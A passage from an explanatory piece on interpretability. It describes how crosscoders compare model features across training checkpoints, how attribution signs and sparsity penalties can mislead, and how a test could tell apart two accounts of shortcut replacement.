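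| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man" as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Features for particular word endings tended to matter early, and more general grammatical features later. The shares don't show whether the general features use the specific ones or replace them.

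For a model with a shortcut, the crosscoder would cover checkpoints before, during and after the late rise. The core-then-extend account predicts that the features behind the shortcut still matter for robust answers at the end of training, and that removing them weakens the features that appeared later. The switching account predicts that the shortcut features have almost no effect on robust answers by then.

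These shares don't show whether a feature helps or harms, so the sign of each effect is essential. Dahiya and Blondin found that disrupting the activations at the repeated name's second mention improved the early model's margin by 0.92 but worsened the final model's by 4.13. A feature with those effects would have shares of 0.18 and 0.82 and would seem only to have grown in importance, even though it had switched from harming the margin to helping it.

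The method can also make a shared feature look new. Crosscoders often enforce sparsity with a penalty that shrinks a feature's entries in D_c. This penalty can shrink them to zero for one checkpoint even when the feature is present there. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines this problem in Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, and compares the penalty with BatchTopK, which directly limits the average number of active features. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a BatchTopK crosscoder with 32,768 features, about 50 of them active per token, to compare Qwen3 models before and after training on a teacher's feedback.

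A feature can persist while its direction changes. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes a method that would show such a change, which is to follow each feature's column of D_c through models trained on successive tasks. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders only on the middle layer, but a test of the two accounts needs at least two layers, one where the model encodes word matches and a later one where it uses them. It also needs path patching between the features in those layers.
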